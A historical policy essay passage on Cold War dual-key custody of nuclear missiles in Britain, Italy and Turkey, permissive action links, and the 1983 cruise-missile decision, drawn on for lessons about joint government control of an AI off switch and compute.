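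The crews also looked for ways round the dual key. Another launch control officer told Twigge and Scott that this was "a game we all played", apparently to improve the system and not to defeat it. The operators of a lock have more time to study it than anyone else, so designers of an AI off switch should ask its operators about weaknesses and pay them for any they find.

Twigge and Scott judge that the British veto was stronger than the American one. Only one American took part in a launch, and he could not have run the countdown without the British crew, so they consider it "virtually inconceivable" that the United States could have overridden a British refusal. British crews might just possibly have armed their missiles without American consent, as the Thors never received the coded locks, or PALs. Nothing suggests that any RAF crew thought of doing this.

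The two keys gave each government the same right to refuse, but the British operated the missile and greatly outnumbered the Americans in the launch crew, so Eisenhower had been wrong to call manning a technicality. A foreign inspector who held one of the keys to a data centre staffed by hundreds of the operator's engineers would be in much the same position as the American officer, unless the lock also needed something that nobody on the site had.

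The United States did have a slower form of control that no British crew could bypass, because all the spare parts for Thor came from America. In May 1962 Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary, told Britain that American logistical support would end after October 1964. The Federation of American Scientists attributes the British decision to retire the missiles to this announcement. Twigge and Scott give more weight to British doubts about the weapon itself. Peter Thorneycroft, who became defence minister that summer, thought Thor expensive and too vulnerable to survive a Soviet first strike. In either case, Britain could not have kept the missiles working for long without American support. But withholding parts does not disable a system immediately, so this kind of control would add little to an AI off switch in an emergency.

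### The alert of October 1962

In October 1962 the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba and demanded their removal. By Saturday 27 October, British leaders thought an American attack on the island might be a day or two away. At eleven that morning Macmillan met Sir Thomas Pike, the head of the RAF. Macmillan wanted Bomber Command ready but not alerted, and he ruled out any preparation that outsiders could see. Pike passed the message to Air Marshal Sir Kenneth Cross, who commanded the bombers and the Thors. At about one o'clock Cross ordered a precautionary alert, which he had standing authority to do without asking a politician.

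The crews made 59 of the 60 Thors ready to launch in 15 minutes. According to a report of Cross's conference with his commanders the next month, this had required only "use of the telephone".

Historians disagree about how large a step this was. Twigge and Scott count 39 missiles at about 30 minutes' readiness before the alert, with the rest a day or two away. Clive Richards of the RAF's Air Historical Branch, writing for the Royal Air Force Historical Society, found higher figures. A memorandum of December 1961 gave an average of 45 to 50 missiles permanently at 15 minutes' readiness, and a letter gave 54 by the end of 1962. The alert therefore added between five and twenty missiles to those already close to launch. Richards found no official record of any Thor being brought closer to launch than 15 minutes. Twigge and Scott mention contested evidence that crews raised some of the missiles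 and may have fuelled them.

Cross gave the order on his own authority, apparently without consulting the Americans. Officers of the 7th Air Division must have known about the alert, since they worked at the launch sites. Their authentication officers normally kept the American keys in a safe, but during the crisis they wore them round their necks. The historian Scott Sagan, however, found no sign in the available records that senior people in Washington knew of the British alert. Cross later said he had tried to reach the Strategic Air Command during the crisis, but there was "no one at the end of the phone". His senior staff officer, Stewart Menaul, remembered continuous contact, but his account conflicts with the RAF's records on other points, including whether an exercise was already under way.

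Nobody had broken the 1958 agreement, because its clause covered only the decision to launch, and the two keys controlled only the launch itself. An alert required neither the American key nor American consent, although it brought most of the remaining missiles within 15 minutes of firing.

The alert itself could still have been dangerous. Dean Rusk, the American secretary of state, told the British ambassador on 26 October that the situation would become very serious if the Soviet missiles in Cuba moved into a firing position or received their warheads. The Thors had carried their warheads for two years, so a Soviet official who applied Rusk's test to them would have had reason for alarm, and Washington might not have known what had caused it.

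Cross held back from bringing three-quarters of his bombers to readiness because he feared the news might harm the talks between Kennedy and Khrushchev. Aircraft were also hard to hide. A former squadron commander recalls in the Royal Air Force Historical Society's *Journal 26* (2001) that people in a lay-by beside the A1 road could see the bombers at RAF Wittering and hear the loudspeakers announce each change in their readiness. Cross wrote that the Thors, by contrast, "could be alerted inconspicuously" because they were normally kept at 15 minutes' readiness.

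The AI equivalent of an alert would be to gather the chips, prepare the data and test the software for a very large training run, so that only the final approval was missing. If the key holders' consent covers only the run itself, one government can make all these preparations alone and start the run within hours of leaving the agreement. The others would have little time to respond and might be tempted to do the same. An agreement should therefore list the preparatory steps that need consent, or at least notice.

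### Macmillan's offer to immobilise the missiles

On the evening of 26 October Macmillan asked Kennedy by telephone whether it would help the Soviet leaders save face if Britain immobilised its Thors while the two sides negotiated. Kennedy promised to "put that into the machinery", but he worried that too many such offers would draw attention to the American Jupiter missiles in Turkey and Italy. Macmillan then confirmed the idea in writing, proposing that the United Nations supervise the immobilisation of all 60 missiles and suggesting that it might be "less invidious" for Britain to go first than for Turkey to bear the burden.

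By Saturday Macmillan had drafted a message to Khrushchev proposing a standstill. The Soviet Union would stop work on its sites in Cuba, bring in no more ballistic missiles and make the existing ones inoperable under United Nations authority. The United States would lift its naval blockade and take no military action during the standstill. Britain would immobilise the Thors under similar arrangements for the same period.

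British experts had worked out how inspectors could confirm that missiles were out of use. Crews would take the missiles off their launch ramps and place them apart under cover, and inspectors would need to look only at the empty ramps. The experts argued that the Soviet Union would lose little by agreeing, because its missiles in Cuba normally took four to eight hours to prepare and putting them back on the ramps would add little time. That short delay also limited what the plan could achieve, since either side could have returned its missiles to service within a day.

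Sir Harold Caccia, who had signed the Thor agreement as ambassador in Washington, now ran the Foreign Office. He suggested discussing with U Thant, the acting secretary-general of the United Nations, whether to immobilise the Thors, but he opposed a British call for a summit. He warned that if Macmillan asked Kennedy for more time, the president would conclude that Britain "had wanted to chicken out". When the British ambassador to the United Nations saw U Thant that Saturday, his instructions allowed him to offer to immobilise the Thors if it would make all the difference, but he did not mention the missiles.

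Overnight Kennedy's adviser McGeorge Bundy told Macmillan's private secretary that the president thought the proposal "not yet right", and that the Thors might be worth offering if the crisis grew worse. By then Macmillan's colleagues were worried that the offer looked like appeasement. On Sunday 28 October Moscow announced that it would dismantle the missiles in Cuba, and the offer lapsed. McNamara later thought that Kennedy's response had been a polite refusal. Bundy guessed that the president had wanted to keep the option open without Britain acting until he asked.

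Britain could have kept every Thor on the ground on its own, since its officers held the keys that started the launch. The agreement did not specify who could take the missiles out of service, but British crews were physically able to do so. Macmillan still sought Kennedy's approval, because acting alone might have damaged the alliance. A government that holds a key to an AI training run may hesitate in the same way if the other key holder is also its main protector.

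The British veto did not reassure Khrushchev either. He could not know whether a British officer would turn a key, and he had no reason to trust a promise that the officer would not. A United Nations inspector could, however, check that a launch ramp was empty. Two partners can restrain each other with keys that nobody else sees, but a rival will want evidence that the activity has stopped.

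## How custody slipped in Italy and Turkey, and the coded locks that followed

The two-key system worked in Britain, which had a stable government and launch crews that both allies trusted. The United States used the same system for its Jupiter missiles in Italy and Turkey. It also put nuclear bombs on allied aircraft, with an American sentry instead of a key. By the end of 1960, members of Congress who had toured the sites thought the United States no longer had real custody of the weapons.

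### The Jupiters and the aircraft on alert

The Jupiter was an intermediate-range missile like Thor. According to Bernstein (1980), in *The Cuban Missile Crisis*, most governments on the European continent turned it down because they feared provoking the Soviet Union and, in many cases, opposition at home. Only Italy and Turkey accepted. Italy took 30 missiles at ten sites, and Turkey took 15 at five.

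Under an agreement of October 1959, Turkey owned its missiles, while the United States owned the warheads and kept them in the custody of its own forces. NATO's supreme commander could order a launch only if both governments approved, and soldiers from both countries manned the sites. Bernstein calls this "in principle, a dual-veto system". In Italy, the Italian Air Force operated the missiles and Americans controlled the arming of the warheads. The launch control officer at Gravina di Puglia was an Italian lieutenant, Fiorentino Efaicchio. His memories appear in a history of the missile brigade, *La 36ª Aerobrigata Interdizione strategica* (Mariani, 2022).

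A launch required two keys in the control panel, one held by the American custodian and the other by an officer of the host's missile unit. The Office of the Assistant to the Secretary of Defense (Atomic Energy) wrote that once the warheads were on the missiles, American custody "hung by the thin thread" of one key. Under the plans for the Turkish squadron, it would be able to fire all 15 missiles within 15 minutes of an order.

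The agreement did not settle what would happen if one government, or a frightened crew, tried to launch alone. Some American officials saw this danger before the missiles arrived. In a top-secret memorandum since published by the National Security Archive, Henry Owen of the State Department's planning staff warned that Turkey would have "more or less indefinitely continuing power to start general war" by firing in haste or by mistake. He also thought the missiles would be hard to take back if an irresponsible government came to power.

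American control was weaker still over weapons on aircraft. In January 1960 General Norstad, the supreme commander, decided to place allied strike squadrons on quick reaction alert, with complete nuclear weapons aboard some of the aircraft. The procedures took effect that July. He authorised the allies he believed capable to keep two aircraft per squadron ready within 15 minutes, and by 1962 the usual number was four. The rules required an American custodian to keep each weapon under his control until Norstad released it.

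By 1965, according to the New Zealand Press Association's newspaper report *N.A.T.O. Allies Have Nuclear Warheads*, at least two American sentries guarded each armed aircraft, and the allied pilot could not enter the cockpit without their approval. The aircraft waited near the end of the runway, and the United States did not let them fly patrols. But well-placed sources admitted that American control had at times existed "more in principle than in fact". Late in 1961, according to the same report, an official of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the civilian agency that produced the warheads, asked President Kennedy whether he realised that a Belgian pilot could start a third world war. The Pentagon had not told Kennedy exactly how it was arming allied aircraft.

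### What the congressional inspectors found

In November and December 1960 a subcommittee of Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, led by Congressman Holifield, inspected 15 nuclear installations in eight countries, from Britain to Turkey. Its report reached Kennedy in February 1961, a few weeks after he took office. The members called the custody system fictional and accused the State and Defense departments of failing to follow the intent of the Atomic Energy Act.

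The quarrel was partly about the word "custody", which never appears in the Act. The Act speaks of possession. The Office of the Assistant to the Secretary of Defense (Atomic Energy) traces "custody" to Dulles's offer of warheads to NATO in December 1957. NATO's military headquarters then defined it by the same act-of-force test that the Pentagon used, without specifying how much force. The committee objected to substituting custody for possession. A sentry beside a loaded allied aircraft might amount to custody under the new definition, but it was much harder to argue that the United States alone still possessed the bomb.

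Holifield made the complaint in September 1962 to General Lyman Lemnitzer, who was about to succeed Norstad. In the transcript by the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (1962), Holifield conceded that the United States had "technical custody" but said that for practical purposes it had handed custody over to friendly nations and kept "just a token".

Many of the weaknesses were mundane. One base relied on commercial and local telephone lines to reach Norstad in Paris. A rifle bullet could pierce a Jupiter missile's skin and disable it. The subcommittee wanted at least two American custodians with every weapon in transit, regardless of what guards the host provided. It also wanted American vehicles always on hand to evacuate the warheads, and American equipment to destroy them if evacuation failed. It asked for training manuals in the language of the people using them; some Turkish pilots had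 to leave nuclear training to learn English.

The Defense Department also did not tell the committee about the alert order until after the procedures were in force. Arrangements between the American armed services and their foreign counterparts set much of the detail on custody, and Congress did not review them. The subcommittee wanted the basic rules moved into agreements between governments, which it could examine. An AI treaty could go wrong in the same way if ministers agreed on joint control and engineers later decided, in a technical annex, who could enter the building and restart the machines.

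Even the State Department was poorly informed. It assured the Soviet Union that the United States kept exclusive custody of the weapons for NATO forces, and only afterwards asked the Pentagon what technical arrangements supported that assurance. The Pentagon had never volunteered this information. When the department arranged for one of its officials to visit some typical sites, it was careful not to present the trip as policing. In April 1962 its senior officials for atomic energy and for Europe submitted their own survey, Farley and Tyler's *Survey of NATO Nuclear Storage Sites in Europe* (1962). A ministry should have its own staff inside a data centre before it promises a rival that the centre is under joint control.

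The subcommittee set out six ways to arrange possession of the weapons:

1. The United States could possess and guard everything itself.
2. It could go back to storing each warhead apart from the allied missile or aircraft, as Congress had expected in 1958.
3. It could continue with the existing fiction.
4. It could openly accept joint possession, through multinational NATO task forces.
5. It could transfer the weapons, or control of them, to an independent NATO force.
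6. It could give them to individual allies on different terms.

The second option would have restored convincing custody but slowed the response, and the need for speed had already ended separate storage in Britain. The fourth would have made the law match how the alert aircraft were actually held, but Congress would have had to amend it. The Eisenhower administration had resisted any such change, arguing that a statute on joint possession would limit American freedom of action.

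Kennedy adopted none of the last three. He kept the armed aircraft on alert and tried to make American control real by other means, first by withholding new weapons. In February 1961 the AEC held back deliveries that Eisenhower had authorised four days before leaving office. Kennedy released the weapons for American forces in May but stopped further deliveries for allied forces until April 1962. Withholding warheads was a more reliable control than a key, since an ally could not misuse a warhead it did not have, but it did nothing about the warheads already in Europe.

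Holifield told Lemnitzer that a recent inspection had found much better security at the sites and more careful selection of American custodians, including checks on their emotional stability. He still wanted Congress to change the law if military needs required it, because his colleagues believed the old rule was in force. Senator Wallace Bennett, who had been on the 1960 tour, feared that local pressures could gradually weaken custody until little of it remained except on paper.

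### Turkey's weapons in a coup and an embargo

The committee's staff had Turkey in mind. American bombs had been there since February 1959 and Honest John rockets since May of that year. In May 1960 the Turkish army overthrew the government. The staff later told State Department officials that coup leaders might seize a badly protected weapon and use it to threaten their rivals or the government. They called this a "real threat in Turkey" and said the situation had been so unstable that Norstad twice almost ordered all the weapons out.

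Norstad denied it when he saw a record of the conversation. In his account, reported by the National Security Archive, the committee had asked what precautions his command took during the coup and was told that staff had checked, as a matter of routine, that the standing evacuation plans were up to date. Norstad said he had not known of the check at the time.

Both sides had a stake in the dispute, since the staff were building a case against the Pentagon's custody arrangements and Norstad was defending arrangements he had approved. His version is more precise, and the committee's claim came from people outside his headquarters. But in both versions, someone in the American command thought during the coup that it was worth checking how to get the weapons out.

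The staff also reported that a Turkish general had complained at a cocktail party that NATO was too defensive and should launch a preemptive war. Such a casual remark is poor evidence of a plan, but it helps explain why the staff did not want a warhead's safety to depend on one officer's judgment.

The worries returned in 1974, when Turkey invaded Cyprus after Greece's military rulers had staged a coup there. Greece and Turkey were both NATO allies with American nuclear weapons on their soil. Henry Kissinger, the secretary of state, assured the British foreign secretary that the weapons in both countries had been "secured". *Permissive Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography* (Bellovin, 2004) mentions an apparent "staredown" that year between the army and air force of one of the two countries over American weapons. It does not say which country, and the story still needs to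 be confirmed.

The evidence for the following year is firmer. In February 1975 Congress cut off military aid to Turkey, and the Turkish government responded by closing most American installations. It left open the air bases at Incirlik and Izmir, which had NATO missions. That August President Ford discussed the weapons with James Schlesinger, the defense secretary, and General George Brown, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Brown reported that during the takeover "a couple of Turks wandered into these areas", apparently the storage sites. An American officer who was cut off from outside contact could decide whether to open fire, and Brown wanted to limit that discretion to obvious raids. To avoid a "nasty incident", Schlesinger proposed telling the Turkish government that there had been some mistake and then removing the weapons.

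The Turks made no move against the weapons, and Brown thought they had behaved responsibly. But for a time the weapons' security depended on the restraint of Turkish troops and the temper of an isolated American officer. The act-of-force test did not help him decide whether two soldiers wandering in counted as an act of force.

In both 1960 and 1975, American officials considered how to get the weapons out of Turkey. The foreign key holders could not remove a data centre if they quarrelled with its host state, nor could they expect a few inspectors to hold the building, and an operator could copy the saved model weights elsewhere during the dispute. They would therefore need some way to stop the chips from a distance.

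### Kennedy's order to disable the Jupiters

In 1961 the Kennedy administration considered cancelling the Turkish Jupiters because they were vulnerable to a first strike. The Joint Committee wanted an American Polaris submarine in their place. But Turkey objected strongly, Norstad stressed the missiles' military value, and George McGhee of the State Department advised that cancelling them might look weak after Kennedy's difficult summit with Khrushchev in Vienna. The deployment went ahead. Chester Bowles, the under secretary of state, asked McNamara to make sure that the Turks could not use the missiles without American cooperation. McNamara replied that the Pentagon was applying the "best feasible methods of control".

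The missiles became operational in about July 1962. That October, during the crisis over Soviet missiles in Cuba, Kennedy doubted that existing orders would prevent an unauthorised launch. An article on the History News Network recounts how he pressed Paul Nitze, a senior Pentagon official, until Nitze said, "I've got your point, we'll do it again." Within an hour General Maxwell Taylor, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, sent NATO's commander an urgent message that nobody was to fire a Jupiter in Turkey or Italy without specific authorisation from the president. If anyone tried, even after a nuclear attack, the American custodians were to destroy the weapons or put them out of action.

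The second half of the order was necessary because two keys were not enough. It required a small group of Americans, among the host's troops and possibly under attack, to wreck a missile that those troops wanted to fire. The order also covered only the American veto. Taylor's instruction specified the president's authorisation and left the consent of the Italian and Turkish governments to the existing agreements.

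During the same crisis, the White House loosened control elsewhere. On 25 October it lifted part of an earlier restriction and allowed weapons to be loaded onto NATO's alert aircraft. Tighter orders for the Jupiters and looser ones for the bombers both made sense to a government preparing for war. Designers of an AI off switch should expect similar pressure, since a government that thinks a rival is about to pull ahead may want more control over its partner's computing and fewer restrictions on its own.

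### Removing the missiles without telling the hosts why

The crisis ended with a deal that Italy and Turkey knew nothing about. Robert Kennedy, the president's brother and attorney general, agreed with the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, that the Jupiters would leave Turkey within four or five months. In return, the Soviet Union would withdraw its missiles from Cuba. The United States would also promise not to invade the island. The deal did not mention Italy, but according to the National Security Archive (2023), the United States had to remove its Jupiters from there too, to make the Turkish withdrawal less conspicuous.

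American officials presented the removal of the Jupiters as modernisation. Polaris submarines, which were much harder to attack, would patrol the Mediterranean instead. McNamara told the Turkish defence minister, Ilhami Sancar, that the United States had refused to discuss with the Soviets any comparison between the Jupiters and the missiles in Cuba. This was misleading. He also kept the reason from his own side, putting John McNaughton, the Pentagon's chief lawyer, in charge of the removal and telling him not to ask why.

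Both hosts understood that they could lose joint control of the weapons. An Italian government paper proposed keeping the dual key in some form, perhaps through submarines with mixed crews, so that using the new weapons would need both governments' consent. Feridun Erkin, the Turkish foreign minister, also thought bilateral control should mean mixed crews. He told the American ambassador of a general uneasiness that "things may be happening which affect Turkey" without its government's knowledge. The United States refused to have Turks aboard. It offered both countries a part in choosing targets at NATO headquarters, and offered Turkey early delivery of new fighter-bombers, more military aid than planned and a submarine visit to the port of Izmir.

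Dismantling of the Jupiter missiles began in Italy on 1 April 1963 and in Turkey on 15 April, and the last missile in Turkey came down on 24 April. Mariani records that the order reached the Italian bases suddenly, when the brigade had only recently become operational. In 1970 İsmet İnönü, who had led the Turkish government during the crisis, told parliament that Turkey had learned of an American deal with the Soviet Union.

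Turkey's key could prevent a launch, but it gave Turkey no say over whether the United States traded the missiles away. Washington still had the warheads, the replacement submarines and the aid budget to use in negotiations over everything except launch. Telling Turkey about the trade might have been risky, since its generals had opposed cancelling the missiles in 1961 and could have delayed a settlement while the two superpowers were close to war. Even so, a partner that later learns of a secret trade will trust the next joint arrangement less. An AI agreement should specify who must consent to removing or replacing the switch, and whether two key holders may settle that between themselves in an emergency.

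### What a coded lock does

The same 1960 inspection led to the permissive action link (PAL). Holifield recalled that Harold Agnew, a physicist advising the committee, suggested an electronic device with a master control in American hands, to guard against seizure of the weapons or "a Colonel's Revolt". The AEC's laboratories began work on it soon after the inspection.

Others in Washington were reaching similar conclusions. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation, February 21, among Wohlstetter, Wiesner, Owen, and Stern* records that Marvin Stern, a Pentagon scientist, had studied the safety of American strategic forces and thought the problems would be even more serious with weapons for NATO. A few Soviet warheads could destroy the top commands and prevent any order to attack, but he found that the military did not worry that its forces would fail to act, because it expected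 aircraft commanders to know what to do. That expectation is alarming for control because it assumes that officers will act without an order.

A July 1961 State Department memorandum describes Stern's proposed remedy, an "interlock" that would keep a weapon inert but let "anyone" with the key make it usable in a moment. Diplomats also had reason to want it, because Italian negotiators had repeatedly raised the question of safety and one accidental explosion could have ended the stockpile programme.

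The inner workings of a PAL are secret. Bellovin, a computer security researcher who used only public sources, infers that it interrupts something every detonation needs, probably the electrical path to the detonators. A protective skin makes it hard to reach and bypass the mechanism. The lock does not contain its own code, so taking one apart should not reveal it. Newer versions permanently disable the weapon after too many wrong attempts. Early PALs were less secure, and a skilled person could bypass them, though with difficulty.

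The general rule Bellovin draws from this is to find the one path an action must take and block it. A sentry on the ladder to the cockpit blocks only one approach to the bomb, but a lock inside the bomb still works if someone overpowers the sentry.

### The order of June 1962

In April 1962 Kennedy directed the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) to develop permissive action links (PALs) for weapons supporting allied forces. He then asked Jerome Wiesner, his science adviser, how quickly the government could fit them and at what cost. Wiesner's reply is attached to the White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962), the order known as National Security Action Memorandum (NSAM) 160.

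Wiesner listed four things a lock might do, in order of increasing technical difficulty. It might stop a single deranged person, meet the legal and political requirements of American control, prevent unauthorised use by American or allied troops under high tension or in combat, or keep a weapon useless after an organised group or a foreign government had seized it. He thought the available equipment would probably stop a lone individual and would deter unauthorised use by troops. It could not guarantee that a seized weapon would stay useless, because that would require the weapon to destroy itself when someone tried to bypass the lock.

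There were three kinds of equipment. Warheads for longer-range missiles and most bombs would get an electromechanical lock that needed a preset number. Some bombs that were hard to modify would get a combination lock over the socket for the arming plug, which the bomb needed to detonate. Crews would keep the arming plugs for these bombs, and for short-range weapons such as the Honest John, in safes built to destroy their contents. The Davy Crockett, a very small missile for use near the front, was too awkward to include.

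Wiesner gave Kennedy five options:

| Option | Weapons to be locked | Total cost | Expected completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Jupiter warheads, and bombs for allied aircraft on quick alert | $2.9 million | June 1963 |
| 2 | All weapons for allied forces, except British systems based in Britain | $8.1 million | October 1963 |
| 3 | All weapons for allied forces | $10.2 million | December 1963 |
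| 4 | As option 3, plus weapons for American forces committed to NATO, except those based in Britain | $15.2 million | March 1964 |
| 5 | As option 4, plus American weapons based in Britain and on carriers in European waters | $23.4 million | August 1964 |

On 6 June 1962 Kennedy chose the fifth option. His order covered all nuclear weapons assigned then or later to NATO commands, whether for American or allied forces. The Jupiters were gone two months before even the quickest option would have been finished.

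### Who resisted, and why

The Joint Committee had asked for the locks, but it objected to how widely Kennedy wanted to use them. Holifield wanted them where foreign troops surrounded the weapons. He argued that they might cause delay for no benefit on American ships and wherever else only Americans held the weapons. Lemnitzer agreed. In a nuclear war, an explosion might destroy a headquarters or cut its communications, leaving American troops with weapons they could not unlock. A device rushed into service could leave American forces "disarmed in effect".

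This was a serious objection, because a lock that opens only on a message from above fails when communications do. Wiesner answered that any level of command could hold the code. If necessary, headquarters could release it to the American custodian in the field, and the weapon would be as ready as it was before the lock. But control would also return to its old level, because a PAL moves the American decision away from the site only while the code is held elsewhere.

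The argument over American weapons was partly about equal treatment within NATO. Holifield complained that officials in the White House and the departments wanted the same rules for every member. When the government decided not to give two-stage weapons, the more powerful hydrogen bombs, to allied aircraft on alert, it had also withdrawn them from American aircraft on alert. Holifield and Lemnitzer replied that NATO had never meant every member to have the same forces, and that the law required Congress to judge each country separately.

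Their reading of NATO's history was reasonable, but Kennedy's choice had a political advantage, because an ally could hardly treat the lock as an insult when American units in Europe had to accept it too. Likewise, a government that wants locks on other countries' AI data centres will find them easier to negotiate if it also installs them in its own.

Bellovin adds that officers resented the suggestion that American troops could not be trusted and feared that the locks would make the weapons less reliable. Wiesner thought the equipment was too simple to affect reliability. The generals eventually accepted the locks because they could place locked weapons nearer the front with less fear that Soviet troops would capture and use them. Companies that run data centres may likewise accept a lock more readily if it also protects their chips and models from theft.

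Installation was slower than the order implied. The government gave the project its highest national priority in March 1963, according to a list of records in The President and the Bomb's *Document Library*. The list also shows that the government was discussing modified installation in July 1964, a month before Wiesner's date for completing the work. According to Bellovin, some weapons in Greece or Turkey still had no PAL in 1974, and half of all PALs in 1981 were mechanical combination locks, which Wiesner had recommended only as a stopgap.

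Bellovin also reports that the launch code for American land-based missiles was once set to eight zeros, though the Air Force has denied this. If true, the missiles had locks that every crew could have opened, so the locks gave no real control. An inspector would therefore have to check who knows the code as well as whether a lock is fitted.

### Whose veto the locks strengthened

PALs strengthened the American veto but did not give the host government one, because it received no part of the code. Wiesner's four aims included American control and protection against foreign seizure, but not the consent of the country where the weapon was kept. If the United States sent the custodian the correct code, the lock would open whether or not the president had spoken to the host's prime minister.

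PALs did not weaken the host's veto, which still came from its aircraft, missiles and crews. A Belgian pilot could refuse to take off whether or not the bomb was locked. But PALs did strengthen the American veto. With Thor, the British could hold back a whole launch crew, while the Americans relied on one person with a key. With a PAL, the American veto no longer depended on the custodian's physical safety, as long as headquarters kept the code and nobody could bypass the lock.

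The locks also helped host governments, though less obviously. A civilian government in Ankara or Rome had as much reason as Washington to fear that its own officers might seize a weapon, and an American lock would make a seized weapon much less useful. But this protected the host only against its own rebels. For weapons that American troops would deliver, Kennedy's order added a lock that only Americans could open, and the host supplied no pilot or launch crew who could refuse.

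NATO did not adopt a code split between two governments, which would have required both to consent. Anyone who proposes a coded lock on AI chips as a form of joint control should therefore have to show that no single government can produce a valid code. Otherwise the other governments have no veto, like Italy and Turkey after April 1963, when the missiles that needed their officers' keys were gone and the submarines that replaced them had only American crews.

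## Whether a promise is enough, as Britain decided on cruise missiles in 1983

When American missiles returned to Britain in 1983, twenty years after the last Thors left, the British government had no key to them. It relied on an American promise that the two governments would decide together before anyone fired. Ministers privately weighed this promise against having a key, then defended the promise in Parliament. The records of both discussions are now open.

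The weapons were ground-launched cruise missiles, small pilotless jet aircraft that each carried one nuclear warhead. In December 1979 NATO decided to put 464 of them in five countries, and 108 Pershing II ballistic missiles in West Germany, unless negotiations made this unnecessary. It was responding to the SS-20, a new Soviet missile with three warheads. The Soviet Union aimed most of its SS-20s at Western Europe. According to Hansard (1983), Britain agreed to take 160 cruise missiles on 40 launch vehicles, which the United States would own and operate. In a crisis the vehicles would leave their bases and hide in the countryside. The first missiles reached Greenham Common, an air base about 50 miles west of London, on 14 November 1983.

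### A promise about bases

The promise dated from 1951, when Clement Attlee and Harry Truman reached an understanding about American forces in Britain. Churchill and Truman published it in January 1952. Under it, the use of the bases in an emergency would be "a matter for joint decision" by the two governments. Macmillan told Parliament in 1960 that this was not limited to nuclear weapons (Hansard, 1960).

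The text mentions bases but not missiles. In February 1983 William Rodgers, a former Labour defence minister who had joined the new Social Democratic Party (SDP), asked whether "use" included launching a missile or arming its warhead. Peter Blaker, the armed forces minister, refused to go into detail. The question mattered more for cruise missiles than for bombers, because firing a missile from a wood some miles away is arguably not a use of the base.

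The procedures for carrying out the promise were secret. Robert Murphy of the State Department and Sir Patrick Dean, a British diplomat, had drawn them up in June 1958, and later leaders updated and reaffirmed them, as Jones explains in *A matter of joint decision* (2024). The Murphy–Dean agreement was not binding, and its main purpose, according to the National Security Archive, was to get the nuclear forces in Britain into action with minimum delay if war broke out.

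Under the US and UK governments' *Report to the President and the Prime Minister* (1958), the two leaders would speak personally. The president would then authorise the attack, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff would send the orders. The American half of the procedures has no step for the Joint Chiefs, or anyone below them, to check that the prime minister had agreed.

Murphy–Dean also let commanders act before the leaders spoke. If warned of a Soviet attack, the head of Strategic Air Command could send his alert bombers towards their targets under "positive control", meaning they would not cross a fixed line without further orders.

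### What ministers said in private

By early 1983 the two governments were rewriting Murphy–Dean to cover cruise missiles. Margaret Thatcher, the prime minister, and a few senior colleagues discussed the revision on 8 and 28 March. About 35 members of their party had recently signed a motion calling for a dual key, but its sponsor was persuaded to withdraw it.

The 8 March minutes in the UK Cabinet's *Nuclear Defence Policy* (1983) give the fullest case against a key. The missiles were there to convince the Soviet Union that an attack on Europe would bring an American nuclear response, and they would deter less if a second government could refuse to fire them. Asking for a key would suggest that Britain, which had previously wanted to be sure of American help, now wanted to restrain the United States. If the US government concluded that Britain had lost confidence in it, it might cooperate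 less on Trident, the submarine-launched missile Britain was buying.

A British key would also have led Italy, which was already pressing for some form of dual control, to press harder. For domestic political reasons, West Germany could not accept even an indirect share in controlling a weapon that could hit Soviet territory, and it had agreed to take the missiles only if another European country took them on similar terms. A British key might therefore have undone the whole NATO decision.

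The deterrence argument was about the key itself. The other arguments were mostly about what allies would infer if Britain asked for a key late. They would have been weaker in 1979, when Washington was offering a key to any host that bought the missiles.

Ministers also thought a president was unlikely to break the promise. A president who expected Britain to refuse could instead use any of the many weapons under sole American control. This is a good reason to believe the promise, but it also means that a British key could not have kept Britain out of a nuclear war.

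One suggestion at the meeting was close to dual-key control. The prime minister's agreement might be sent to the base separately, through British channels, and an order to fire would not be valid until that agreement arrived. This would have added the check missing from the 1958 procedures without a new lock, although American crews could still have ignored the rule. Thatcher wanted the arrangements "as watertight as possible", but the idea does not come up again in the minutes of 28 March.

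On 28 March ministers decided not to seek a key for the time being. They accepted that there was a domestic political case for one, and that the existing arrangements would probably never satisfy all their critics. But they thought the objections were stronger, and they could not have negotiated a key before the Commons debate they expected after Easter. According to the UK Cabinet minutes, they told their negotiators not to rule out a key, because public pressure might force them to ask for one later.

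Keeping the option open was also useful in negotiations. Ministers wanted President Reagan to say publicly that no president would authorise the use of nuclear weapons based in Britain without the prime minister's consent. On 8 March they had noted that they might have to tell Washington they could not resist the demand for a key without such a statement.

### Who could move the missiles

The hardest point in the talks was dispersal, the movement of armed missiles off their bases. The British wanted this to require a joint decision. The Americans objected that political leaders had to approve only the use of nuclear weapons, and that protecting the weapons from destruction was up to the military commander.

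Under the compromise draft that ministers approved on 28 March, dispersal would normally need a joint decision, but NATO's supreme commander could order it without fresh approval if the missiles' survival depended on it. Ministers accepted this because missiles that an enemy could destroy on the ground would deter nobody, and because commanders already had similar authority to send up armed aircraft. The agreement would record that the prime minister had "exercised her right of decision" by giving this permission in advance.

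As a safeguard, Michael Heseltine, the defence secretary, proposed that the RAF officer in charge of the British personnel accompanying the missiles should tell his own commander as soon as he heard of an order to disperse, and that the Ministry of Defence police at the bases should report it to the ministry. The government would then learn of the order early enough to try to have it changed. According to the minutes, "These instructions would not be made known to the Americans".

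The reporting line was sensible and required little, but it informed Britain without giving it a veto. Its secrecy was also a drawback, because an American commander who did not know that London would hear at once had no extra reason to call first. Governments with staff at a shared AI data centre could agree openly that those staff will report home when a large job starts.

### The public case for a key

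Rodgers defined most clearly what the critics wanted. Nobody should be able to launch a cruise missile or arm its warhead unless both the president and the prime minister explicitly decided to. Each decision would be sent separately, and personnel from each country would carry it out in the firing system itself.

David Owen, the SDP's leader and a former foreign secretary, argued from precedent. Macmillan had bought Thor to have dual control, and governments of both parties had kept it over the British Army's short-range Lance missiles in Germany. Owen accepted that American submarines and aircraft based in Britain had no second key, but he thought missiles launched from land were different. His SDP colleague Lord Kennet explained that a bomber, unlike a missile, can be recalled after take-off.

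On 14 November, Hansard records, Labour's defence spokesman John Silkin asked twice what orders British forces had if the Americans tried to take the missiles into the countryside without the prime minister's permission. Heseltine said this would not happen, because the missiles could leave the base only with a joint British and American force. But under the draft he had approved in March, NATO's commander could order such a move in an emergency. Heseltine's answer was accurate only if permission given months earlier counted as a joint decision.

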